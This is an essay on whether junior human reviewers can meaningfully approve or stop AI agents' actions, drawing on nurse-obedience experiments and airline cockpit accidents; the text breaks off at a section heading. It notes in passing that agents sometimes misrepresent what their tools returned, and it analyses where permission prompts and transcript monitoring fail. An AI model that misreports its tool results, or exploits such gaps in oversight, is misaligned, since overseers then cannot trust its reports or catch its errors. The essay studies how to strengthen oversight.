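# Can Low-Status Human Reviewers Meaningfully Check AI Agents?

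## What a human check requires and what a reviewer can lack

Human oversight means having a person watch what an automated system does and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies that sell or use AI promise it. More and more of these systems are AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents work through many steps without direct human involvement, and how developers design them to pause along the way and ask the user for approval. A request to approve a single action is called a permission prompt.

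In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a housing charity uses an agent to tidy its list of suppliers. The agent shows an accounts clerk a request to merge 214 duplicate supplier records and delete the originals, with buttons to approve or reject it. Nearly all the pairs are duplicates, but one pair is a roofing firm and a scaffolding firm that share an owner and an address and have separate bank accounts. If the records are merged, the roofer's money will go to the scaffolder. The clerk has been in the job for five weeks. She has forty more requests waiting, and her supervisor counts how many she clears in a day. If she approves the request, the charity's files will show that a person reviewed the change.

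For that entry to mean much, according to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, guard against side effects, follow the agent's plan and keep its earlier actions in mind. The clerk would have to open 214 pairs of records and know something about local builders, but can click to approve without doing any of this. A review is a nominal check if it exists on paper but would rarely change a wrong decision, and a substantive check if it stops a useful share of wrong decisions in time.

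### Authority, expertise and standing

The clerk is a low-status reviewer, meaning someone whose job is to check a decision but who has less authority, expertise or standing than whoever or whatever made it. Authority is the recognised power to stop or change the decision without someone else's permission. Expertise is the knowledge needed to tell a wrong decision from a right one. Standing is a position secure and respected enough that others will listen to the reviewer's objection and the reviewer won't suffer serious consequences for making it.

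A person can have any one of these alone. The clerk has authority, since her reject button works without a countersignature, but she has never heard of either builder and is too new for anyone to take much notice of her. A maintenance officer has the expertise. He has dealt with both builders for years and would spot the mistake at once, but he has no reject button and his manager thinks of him as a complainer. The charity's retired founder has standing, and staff would act at once if she voiced a worry, but she has no login and has never read a supplier record. A person can also have two of the three. A temp on a weekly contract may have the button and know the builders, but lack standing because the agency stops calling people who slow the queue.

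Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are among the scholars who have studied the conditions for effective oversight, but the field has no agreed way of dividing them up. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat authority as a matter of access and permissions, and list skill and willingness to act as separate parts of an overseer's capability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which overseers have authority only if overriding the system doesn't hurt their career where managers measure throughput. It is sensible to demand this of an employer, but the test combines permission to override with safety in doing so, and in practice a reviewer can have the first without the second. The charity can give a reviewer a reject button in an afternoon by changing a setting,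 but her safety in using it depends on how her supervisor behaves over months.

### The steps of a check

A human check stops a wrong action only if the reviewer notices the error, judges it serious, and objects. Someone who can act on the objection must then take it seriously, and the action must stop before it causes harm. Researchers call objecting to a danger "safety voice" and taking such an objection seriously "safety listening."

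Each step can fail for different reasons. Reviewers notice less when they have approval fatigue, a decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. They also notice less because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite evidence against it. Fear makes reviewers less likely to object, and an impatient supervisor is less likely to listen.

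Safety engineers analyse human tasks in much the same way. IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for estimating how often plant operators fail, divides their work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. A critical task fails if any function it requires fails. The method separately estimates the probability P<sub>c</sub> that people err and the probability P<sub>t</sub> that the time available is too short, then combines them as 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). If both are 10%, the operators fail 19% of the time.

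The same arithmetic gives a reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous decisions that the reviewer stops. It is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each one taken only among the cases that got through the step before:

catch rate = P(notices) × P(objects, having noticed) × P(gains a hearing, having objected) × P(action halts in time, after a hearing)

The second factor includes judging the error serious, because a reviewer who notices an error but thinks it minor does not object. Suppose the four values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Out of 1,000 wrong actions, the reviewer notices 500 and objects to 300. She gets a hearing for 240, and 216 are stopped in time. Almost four in five wrong actions go ahead, even though none of the four values looks disastrous.

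| Change made | Noticing | Objecting | Gaining a hearing | Halting in time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| More objections | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| More noticing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.389 |
| More objections, less patience with them | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.203 |

A campaign that raised the objection rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would be a large improvement by most standards, but it would lift the catch rate only to 0.324. Reviewers would still never see half the errors, so the catch rate cannot exceed 0.5 however often they object. The last row covers the case where reviewers object more but many of the new objections are false alarms. Supervisors may then stop listening, and the catch rate can end up lower than where it began. These values are illustrative, but the same multiplication applies to any others.

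The number of steps depends on the system's design. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until the person approves, from a switch, where the system goes ahead unless the person intervenes. At a true gate, the reject button stops the action without anyone else having to hear the objection, so the clerk's catch rate would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With a switch, everything goes through while the reviewer is away. But Baum and Laux point out that having to click "approve" every time does not make someone an overseer if they do it without real judgement. A gate also stops being one if the supervisor can quietly reopen whatever the clerk rejects.

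A reviewer can stop a wrong action only if it reaches them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic on its own internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Even a perfect reviewer will stop very few wrong actions unless the filtering selects the transcripts that contain them.

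### What a stop costs the reviewer

Between noticing a possible error and objecting to it lies a decision, and the reviewer makes it with her own costs in view. Call the personal cost of a false stop F. It covers the time lost, the awkward conversation and the dent in her daily count when the action turns out to have been fine. Call the personal cost of a missed error M, which covers the blame and the bad conscience when she approves something wrong. If she puts the probability of error at p, stopping costs her (1 − p)F on average and approving costs her pM. Stopping pays only when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

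p > F / (F + M)

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived threshold probabilities for deciding whether to withhold treatment, test further or treat at once. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with F and B with M gives the reviewer's threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues also include the decision-maker's own values, so a patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily can rationally require twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

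If F is 9 and M is 1, the clerk's threshold is 0.9. She will approve a merger that she believes is 85% likely to be wrong, and given those values this is the sensible choice for her. If F is 1 and M is 9, the threshold drops to 0.1, and she will stop anything she believes has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

The first pair of numbers is probably closer to the truth for many junior reviewers. A reviewer faces the consequences of a false stop the same afternoon, but those of a missed error come months later, if at all. If the blame for a missed error would amount to 20 units, but managers trace only one bad approval in twenty back to the reviewer who gave it, then M is 1.

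The charity's own threshold is much lower. Suppose a needless stop costs it £10 of staff time and a misdirected payment costs it £990 to put right. By the same formula, it should want a stop whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.01. When the probability is between 0.01 and 0.9, the charity is better off if the clerk rejects the payment, but she is better off approving it. Training alone does not resolve this conflict. It would make her estimate of p more accurate, but she would still approve a payment if her well-founded estimate were 0.6.

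*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two problems with terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error, given the evidence as she perceives it. Expertise affects sensitivity, while F and M affect response bias. An employer who makes it easier to object without improving anyone's expertise will get more correct objections and more mistaken ones.

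Few people do this calculation in their heads. A conscientious clerk may also count the roofer's unpaid invoice as her own loss, which raises M and lowers her threshold. The formula indicates the direction and rough strength of the pressure on a reviewer.

### Catch rate and override rate

Organisations seldom know their reviewers' catch rate, but they can easily measure the override rate, which is the share of all decisions that the reviewer changes, whether or not those decisions were wrong. A reviewer can have a high override rate and a low catch rate, or the reverse.

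A reviewer's override rate doesn't show what share of an agent's errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and its reviewer stops 8 of the wrong ones and 2 good ones. Her override rate is 1%, which looks like rubber-stamping, but she catches 80% of the errors. Suppose a second agent gets 200 of its 1,000 actions wrong, and its reviewer stops 20 of the wrong ones and 30 good ones. His override rate is 5%, but he catches only 10% of the errors.

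Reviewers may rarely override a system because it is usually right, so a low override rate does not show that a check is nominal. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write that when most outputs in a workplace go through unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or a ceremonial review, and that the two need to be distinguished. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high rate is not a sign that the check works either, and recommends that auditors read individual cases alongside the numbers.

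If the system's error rate has been measured by other means, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. She cannot stop more wrong actions than the total number of actions she overrides, so that share cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and she overrides 0.1% of its actions, she catches at most 2% of its errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure is.

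That calculation gives only an upper limit on the catch rate. Measuring the actual rate requires a set of known errors, because errors that everyone missed appear in no log and the total is therefore unknown. The usual solution is to place deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and check whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a version for permission prompts, in which reviewers see proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and testers block each test action before it takes effect.

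If the clerk stopped 11 of 50 seeded errors, her catch rate would be 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%. A test this small can expose a very poor check but can't show which of two mediocre ones is better. It also covers only the mistakes testers have thought to plant. If a seeded error is removed as soon as she rejects it, the rejection delays no real work and annoys no supervisor, so the test is a much better measure of whether she notices errors than of whether she would hold out under pressure. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the resulting dilemma for regulators, who can choose simple checklists that may not work or experiments in each workplace that require a great deal of money and staff.

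### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for the clerk's position. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever is better informed.

Their model has a superior who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates possible projects and recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because a blind choice could easily be worse and his favourite is usually of some use to her too. With E at 0.1 and e at 0.9, she makes the choice in 10% of cases. He makes it in 81%, even though she could overrule him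 every time, and in the remaining 9% neither is informed and no project goes ahead. Overload and urgency both give him more control, since they leave her less time to find things out.

The model also implies that a reviewer has less reason to check a system the more often it is right. The superior's gain from investigating is proportional to (1 − αe)B, where B is the value to her of her best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from her subordinate's favourite, and e is the probability that he is informed. If α is 0.9 and he is informed half the time, the gain is 0.55B. If he is informed nine times in ten, it falls to 0.19B. For the clerk, B is already small because the money belongs to the charity.

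*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Managers are at least near the top of the organisation, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The low-status reviewer is worse placed because she has both the uninformed superior's reason to approve, ignorance, and the junior employee's reason not to object, F.

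Formal authority still has some value when the person holding it is uninformed. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one possible project would do real damage to the superior. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can verify, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. The clerk could likewise reject the merger until the screen shows every pair's bank details side by side. She could then see the mismatch without knowing anything about roofs. The evidence would have to come straight from the records because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents sometimes misrepresent what their tools returned. Her supervisor would also have to accept the delay.

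## Nurses given a dangerous order by a doctor

Nurses held a position like the clerk's long before there was software to check. A doctor decides what drug a patient should have, but a wrong dose reaches the patient only if a nurse gives it. The nurse is a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, because not giving the drug stops the error. The check can still fail if the nurse doesn't notice the error, or notices it but doesn't object. A famous 1966 experiment found both failures.

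### A call from Dr Smith

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues wanted to know how far nurses would obey a doctor when obeying could harm a patient. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 hospital nurses who did not know they were in a study. He introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met, and asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

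The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were sugar. A hidden observer stopped any nurse who approached the patient with the pills. The observer also ended the trial if the nurse began to contact another professional or if ten minutes passed.

A nurse could have refused on any of four grounds: the caller was a stranger, hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the label. Recognizing these grounds required no knowledge of pharmacology. But 21 of the 22 nurses started to comply, and only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

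### What nurses said they would do

At another hospital, 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses read a description of the same situation. Of these 33, 31 said they would refuse, including all the students. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, several of the investigators had not expected many nurses to comply either.

The 33 were not a true control group, which would have differed from the telephoned nurses in only one respect. They worked elsewhere, most had not yet qualified, and they were not randomly assigned. They also had no impatient doctor on the line, and people tend to describe themselves favorably on questionnaires. The experiment therefore can't show how much a given nurse's prediction differs from what that nurse does.

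Later work also suggests that people underestimate obedience. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1963 laboratory study, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Simply Psychology reports that Mazzocco and colleagues (2025) asked 414 adults to predict how people would behave in that study. The adults expected far less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves. A company that asks its reviewers whether they would stop a dangerous action should expect them to say yes, and should give that answer little weight.

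### Not noticing and not objecting

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. About half of the 21 who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

Failing to notice an overdose and noticing it but going ahead are different failures with different remedies. If the nurse who refused had read the label properly, then 11 or 12 of the 22 nurses noticed the overdose and one of them acted on it. If a clearer label had made all 22 notice, and the extra nurses had behaved like those who noticed in the experiment, about two would have refused instead of one. If instead every nurse who noticed had refused, that would have stopped 11 or 12 overdoses, but the other ten or so nurses would still have gone to give a double dose. The split is rough because it relies on what embarrassed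 nurses said afterwards, and they may have found it easier to say they missed the overdose than to admit they saw it and went ahead.

Even the nurses who didn't notice the dose was too high knew they were taking a telephone order from a stranger. They told the interviewers that doctors habitually gave orders this way and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. When staff break a rule every day, another breach doesn't alert them to danger. In a real case in 1986, a man posing as a patient's doctor called a nurses' station at a California hospital and ordered insulin, and the patient nearly died after receiving it. *Hospital to Take Extra Steps to Halt Phony Calls*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the hospital as saying that its staff had followed a procedure consistent with state law. State officials said that telephone orders for medication were common at many hospitals.

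Dr Smith's call also gave the nurse, as reviewer, three personal reasons to comply. A needless stop would have worse consequences for the nurse because it would annoy a doctor (a higher F). A missed error would have milder ones because he had promised to sign the form, so his name would be on it (a lower M). Trust in his training also made an error seem less likely (a lower p). The interviews support the third reason most directly, since the nurses who had seen the dose said they thought it must be safe. The interviewers did not ask them who they thought was responsible.

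*When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (Krackow and Blass, 1995) reports on a questionnaire sent to 500 registered nurses, which asked each to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a doctor. Nurses who had obeyed and nurses who had refused did not differ significantly in demographics or in the circumstances of the incident. They did differ in whom they held responsible for the potential harm, which fits Milgram's idea that obedient people see themselves as agents of someone else's will. But nurses who gave a drug against their judgement have an obvious reason to decide afterwards that the doctor was responsible, so they may have formed that belief only after obeying.

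### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried to repeat Hofling's experiment in conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose, but this time the caller used the name of a real physician they knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 were prepared to give it.

Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact naturally with others will not give an overdose just because a doctor orders it. JoVE credits the result to the chance to discuss the decision. The experiment can't establish either claim, because three things changed at once. The nurses may have refused because they knew what too much Valium does, because a colleague told them not to give it, or because they felt safer questioning a doctor they knew. Nurses in general may also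 have become less deferential over the eleven years that had passed.

Other research makes it plausible that colleagues matter. *The current status of nurses–doctors collaboration in clinical decision and its outcome* (2019), an interview study in Tanzania, found that most nurses whose suggestions a doctor had ignored asked fellow nurses who was right. One nurse recalled that a doctor rejected the two drugs she proposed for a patient with asthma. Her colleagues agreed with her, they gave the drugs anyway, and the patient recovered. Conferring seems to have made the nurses willing to act on one nurse's doubt, though they might have done the same if they had all been wrong.

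Nurses easily lose this kind of support when staff are busy. According to *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* (2024), nurses typically verify doctors' orders, often in pairs, but on crowded wards they sometimes skip the check and follow routine.

### Wrong orders in simulated emergencies

More recently, researchers have mostly used simulations, in which no patient is at risk and an actor can play the erring senior. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) filmed 48 teams from several professions as they treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered the drug procainamide at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half the teams followed the order.

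Every member of those teams had colleagues within earshot, so having peers nearby is clearly not enough, possibly because the senior was within earshot too. A nurse who has put down the telephone can ask a colleague about an order without the doctor hearing, but team members in a resuscitation have to voice any doubt in front of the person who gave the order. Delaloye and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that teams followed the order more often when the actor behaved more hierarchically. The rate also differed significantly between study sites, which suggests that a hospital's habits affect how often teams follow such orders.

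Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) come closer to isolating the step between noticing a danger and objecting to it in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*. They put 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students, one at a time, in a room with an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The actor had instructions to brush off questions and offers of help, and to say, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Unlike Hofling's nurses, who could prevent harm by refusing to act, these students had to step in to stop it.

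The researchers judged that all 59 students realised the patient was in danger. Of these, 38 challenged the doctor directly, for example by telling him to stop, and 21 did not. The students had practised speaking up in a lab session only about two weeks earlier.

On average, the 21 students who did not challenge the doctor made four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times, compared with three of each for the students who did. The 21 said things like "I think that's a little low" and left the doctor to draw the conclusion. One paramedic student said he was qualified to do the procedure himself, but when the doctor gave the line about responsibility, the student answered that he understood. All 21 heard that line, but so did 28 of the students who challenged, a few of whom replied that they were responsible for the patient too. The actors used the line inconsistently,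 so the study can't show how much difference it made.

The largest difference came from the presence of another actor, who played the patient's distraught sister in half the trials. The researchers had included her as a distraction and expected her to make challenges less likely. Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was there and only 6 of 20 when she was not. Violato and colleagues suggest that her distress drew attention to the falling oxygen and made the situation feel urgent. The finding needs repeating, because it was unexpected, came from one group of students, and the paramedics showed no significant difference. It does suggest that people who can already see a problem may still need something to make it feel pressing. The overall challenge rate may be higher than it would be on real wards, since the actors playing the doctor seemed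 more dismissive than commanding and some of them visibly mishandled the instruments.

### When the junior knows better

In some of these experiments, the juniors already had enough expertise to see that the order was wrong. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a simulated patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances on religious grounds. A person needs no medical training to see what is wrong with that order. Most of the trainees complied, and most did not question it even when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team.

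Interviews help explain why people fail to act on what they know. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, ran a simulation in which eight trainee obstetricians saw a foetal heart trace that indicated the need for an urgent caesarean, but their supervisor chose to wait. One trainee wondered afterwards, "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong." Another worried about getting a job. Some felt that their duty ended once they had reported the facts, because the supervisor had made the decision and was responsible for it. One who was ready to insist said that she was with the patient the whole time while the supervisor was there "as a manager." Several wanted an ally, and one said that in real life she would have brought in the charge nurse, who was not included in the simulation.

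A junior who disagrees with a senior usually has good reason to think again. Delaloye (2017), in *An Exploration of Deference Behaviours Exhibited within the Paediatric Resuscitation Environment*, notes that deferring to doctors often leads to appropriate and efficient care. But the same habit lets a senior's occasional dangerous mistake go unchallenged, and the junior can't always tell when the senior is wrong.

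### How much the numbers can bear

| Study | Who faced the error | Went along with it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | Nurses telephoned by a stranger about an unknown drug | 21 of 22 | 78% to 99% |
| Rank and Jacobson | Nurses with a familiar drug, a known doctor's name and colleagues to consult | 2 of 18 | 3% to 33% |
| Delaloye and colleagues | Resuscitation teams with the senior in the room | 24 of 48 | 36% to 64% |
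| Violato and colleagues | Students alone with a senior doctor and a simulated patient | 21 of 59 | 25% to 48% |

The samples are small and the intervals wide, but the intervals for the two telephone experiments are far from overlapping. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so something about the conditions must have mattered a great deal. The simulation rows are harder to compare with the rest because one counts teams and the other counts students who failed to challenge a doctor, which is not the same as carrying out his order.

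Expertise probably helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses recognise the overdose, but the simulations show that people often defer even when they recognise a danger. The evidence that access to peers helps comes from one confounded experiment and interviews with nurses and trainees, and the findings on resuscitation teams are evidence against any simple version of that claim.

These experiments also did not test whether nurses would follow correct orders. Every trial contained an error, so a nurse who refused all telephone orders would have had a perfect score, but would have endangered patients on a ward where most such orders are correct.

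Finding out which of Rank and Jacobson's changes mattered would take eight versions of the call, one for each combination of known or unknown doctor, familiar or unfamiliar drug, and having colleagues present or not. It would also mean deceiving well over a hundred working nurses without their consent, which a modern ethics committee would be unlikely to allow without strict conditions.

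## Junior pilots who saw the captain's error

Cockpit voice recorders show what junior staff said in real emergencies, with their own lives at risk, which the hospital experiments could not. An airliner's captain has final authority over the flight. The first officer, or co-pilot, shares the flying and monitors the captain's decisions, and older aircraft also carried a flight engineer who watched the engines and fuel. Both are trained experts. But an aircraft keeps flying while its crew hesitates, so their check is what Baum and Laux call a switch, and it usually works only if the captain agrees to change the plan.

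### The fuel on United 173

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. Its landing gear came down with a loud thump, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all of it had locked. The captain kept the aircraft circling at 5,000 feet while the crew investigated and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. About an hour later, the plane ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

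The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the cockpit conversation in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The crew began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for roughly an hour at about 220 pounds a minute. After 38 minutes, the captain asked the flight engineer for landing figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at landing. "Not enough," the flight engineer replied, adding that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here." He was right, because they had about 5,000 pounds and fifteen minutes of flying would leave about 1,700. The captain then had him tell the airline's Portland staff that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

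Later the flight engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it," meaning 3,000 pounds, enough for less than 14 minutes of flying. The aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport. The captain said "Okay" and began explaining what to do with the fuel pumps if the landing gear collapsed. The aircraft kept flying away from the airport. When the first officer warned the captain that they were losing an engine, the captain asked, "Why?" The first officer answered, "Fuel." The engine had failed by the time the captain first asked for clearance to land, about 19 nautical miles from the airport.

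The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) points out in *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* that nobody in the cockpit worked out how many minutes the remaining fuel would last. The flight engineer came closest with his remark about fifteen minutes. Otherwise the two juniors asked for or read out fuel quantities, much as Violato's students read out the oxygen level. They left the arithmetic to the captain, who was thinking about the landing gear. The FAA suggests that his much greater flying experience may also have made them less likely to question him.

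The NTSB blamed the accident on the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It cited a contributing factor: the other two men either did not fully grasp how serious the fuel state was or did not get their concern across to him. The Board did not determine which. United's operations manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, so they did not lack permission to speak. The Board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and training in "participative management" for captains.

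### Why first officers hesitate

In a 1971 study at a major airline, Harper, Kidera and Cullen tested whether first officers would act when the captain could not. They had captains feign subtle incapacitation during the final approach in a simulator, in poor weather and visibility. Foushee reports in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984) that about a quarter of these flights "hit the ground" because the first officer did not take control. That figure does not separate first officers who missed the problem from any who noticed it but held back.

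The threshold formula F / (F + M) predicts that junior pilots will rarely stay silent in a real cockpit. A first officer who doesn't challenge a fatal error will probably die with everyone else, so M is enormous, and even a slight suspicion should be enough to justify speaking up. If juniors still hesitate, either they badly underestimate the danger or something other than weighing the consequences is keeping them quiet.

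Foushee, a NASA psychologist, found signs in confidential reports that co-pilots keep quiet partly out of habit. In one report, a captain repeatedly ignored a speed limit from air traffic control, told the co-pilot "I'll do what I want," and later ordered him to "just look out the damn window." In another, a captain climbed past his assigned altitude. The co-pilot first mentioned it too quietly for the captain to hear. He then tried again, pointing at the altimeter, and the captain corrected the mistake. The co-pilot described this captain as very approachable and wrote that he had "no real reason to hold back." He blamed his habit of double-checking everything before speaking, which he thought many co-pilots shared. Foushee argues that hostile captains teach juniors to keep quiet, and that the juniors then do so with friendly captains too. If so, staff may stay quiet for some time after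 a bad supervisor is replaced.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), American Airlines' flight procedures had for more than 25 years required first officers to advise their captains. A captain could disregard a first officer's advice as often as he liked, but the first officer was still "responsible for always offering such advice." The captain could not order him to stop, and the rule protected him from official reprisals. It therefore reduced the penalty for a false alarm (F) and increased the penalty for silence (M), but it did not make the captain listen.

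Crews can probably train more easily for a captain's incapacitation than for a captain who is alert, confident and wrong, because they can rehearse a fixed response to a captain who stops answering. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, such training can virtually eliminate the risk from incapacitation in aircraft with more than one pilot.

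### Errors that nobody challenged

In *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994), the NTSB re-examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including United 173, in which it had found the crew at least partly at fault. It identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the unchallenged error was one the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

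Bad tactical decisions, such as continuing with an unstable approach, were much more likely to go unchallenged than procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. The Board recorded a missing challenge for 28 of the 51 bad decisions (55%) and 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15%). The true shares may be higher, because the Board sometimes had too little evidence to record a missing challenge. The Board suggests that a first officer can point out a forgotten switch without argument, but that questioning a decision may look like an attack on the captain's authority.

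Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were also failures to act. When a captain fails to act, the first officer has no clear moment to speak up, so he may wait in the hope that the captain is about to do it. On United 173, each extra minute of circling looked much like the one before. Permission prompts also give a human reviewer no clear moment to object to an omission, because an AI agent that fails to make a backup doesn't ask anyone to approve skipping it.

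The accident records, like Hofling's interviews, leave some doubt about what people had noticed. The Board could not tell whether a first officer had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet. It also studied no aircraft with the newest automated flight decks, so we can learn little from its figures about pilots misled by automated aids.

To give first officers practice, the Board proposed that the pilot flying a simulator session sometimes make a deliberate mistake for the other pilot to catch. Such a mistake is a seeded error used for training instead of measurement. The Board acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits from the exercise into real flights, but thought the practice was worth the risk.

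### Warnings in 172 accident recordings

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) tested many researchers' assumption that accidents happen because people don't speak up. It used 172 transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people in total. Research assistants went through 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. The assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, but didn't count routine checklist talk. They then scored the response in the next three turns.

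| Response | Score | Example from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Disaffirmed | −1 | On Surinam Airways 764, the first officer said the aircraft looked high, and the captain replied, "Now it's okay." |
| Ignored | 0 | On Air Canada 621, the first officer said the aircraft was low on its approach path, and the captain did not address it. |
| Affirmed | 1 | On Tower Air 41, the first officer doubted they could run up the engines much, and the captain agreed. |
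| Immediate action | 2 | On United 173, the first officer said they couldn't reach any airport, and the captain told him to declare an emergency. |

The last example earned the top score even though the engines were already failing, so a captain can listen fully to a warning that comes too late to help.

Crews voiced concern in 170 of the 172 accidents. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb. On average, about 14% of the crew's speaking turns contained a warning. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that challenges were missing in 31 of 37 accidents, because the NTSB looked for particular errors that nobody had challenged, while Noort and colleagues counted any warning by any crew member, including a captain's remark about the weather. The same crew can therefore appear in both totals. The crew of United 173 mentioned the fuel repeatedly, but nobody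 plainly told the captain to land until the first engine had failed.

Crews usually responded well to warnings. They listened well every time in 82 accidents and repeatedly listened poorly in 33. Good listening often wasn't enough to save the aircraft. Before a US Air Force flight crashed, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew didn't react quickly enough and 24 people died. Poor listening sometimes had causes other than arrogance. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed, but the captain was searching for a strobe light that would help him land and asked where it was.

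Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to juniors than to captains, and that poor listening made people, including juniors, speak up less. Both findings are plausible but less firm than they sound. Listening explains only about 4% of the variation in speaking up between transcripts. The analysis also uses averages for whole transcripts, so it can't establish that people went quiet after a rebuff.

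At least one of the published statistics for the comparison of juniors and captains must be wrong. The paper reports an F value of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. That would be weak evidence of any difference, but the paper reports a p-value of 0.002.

### The flights that a warning saved

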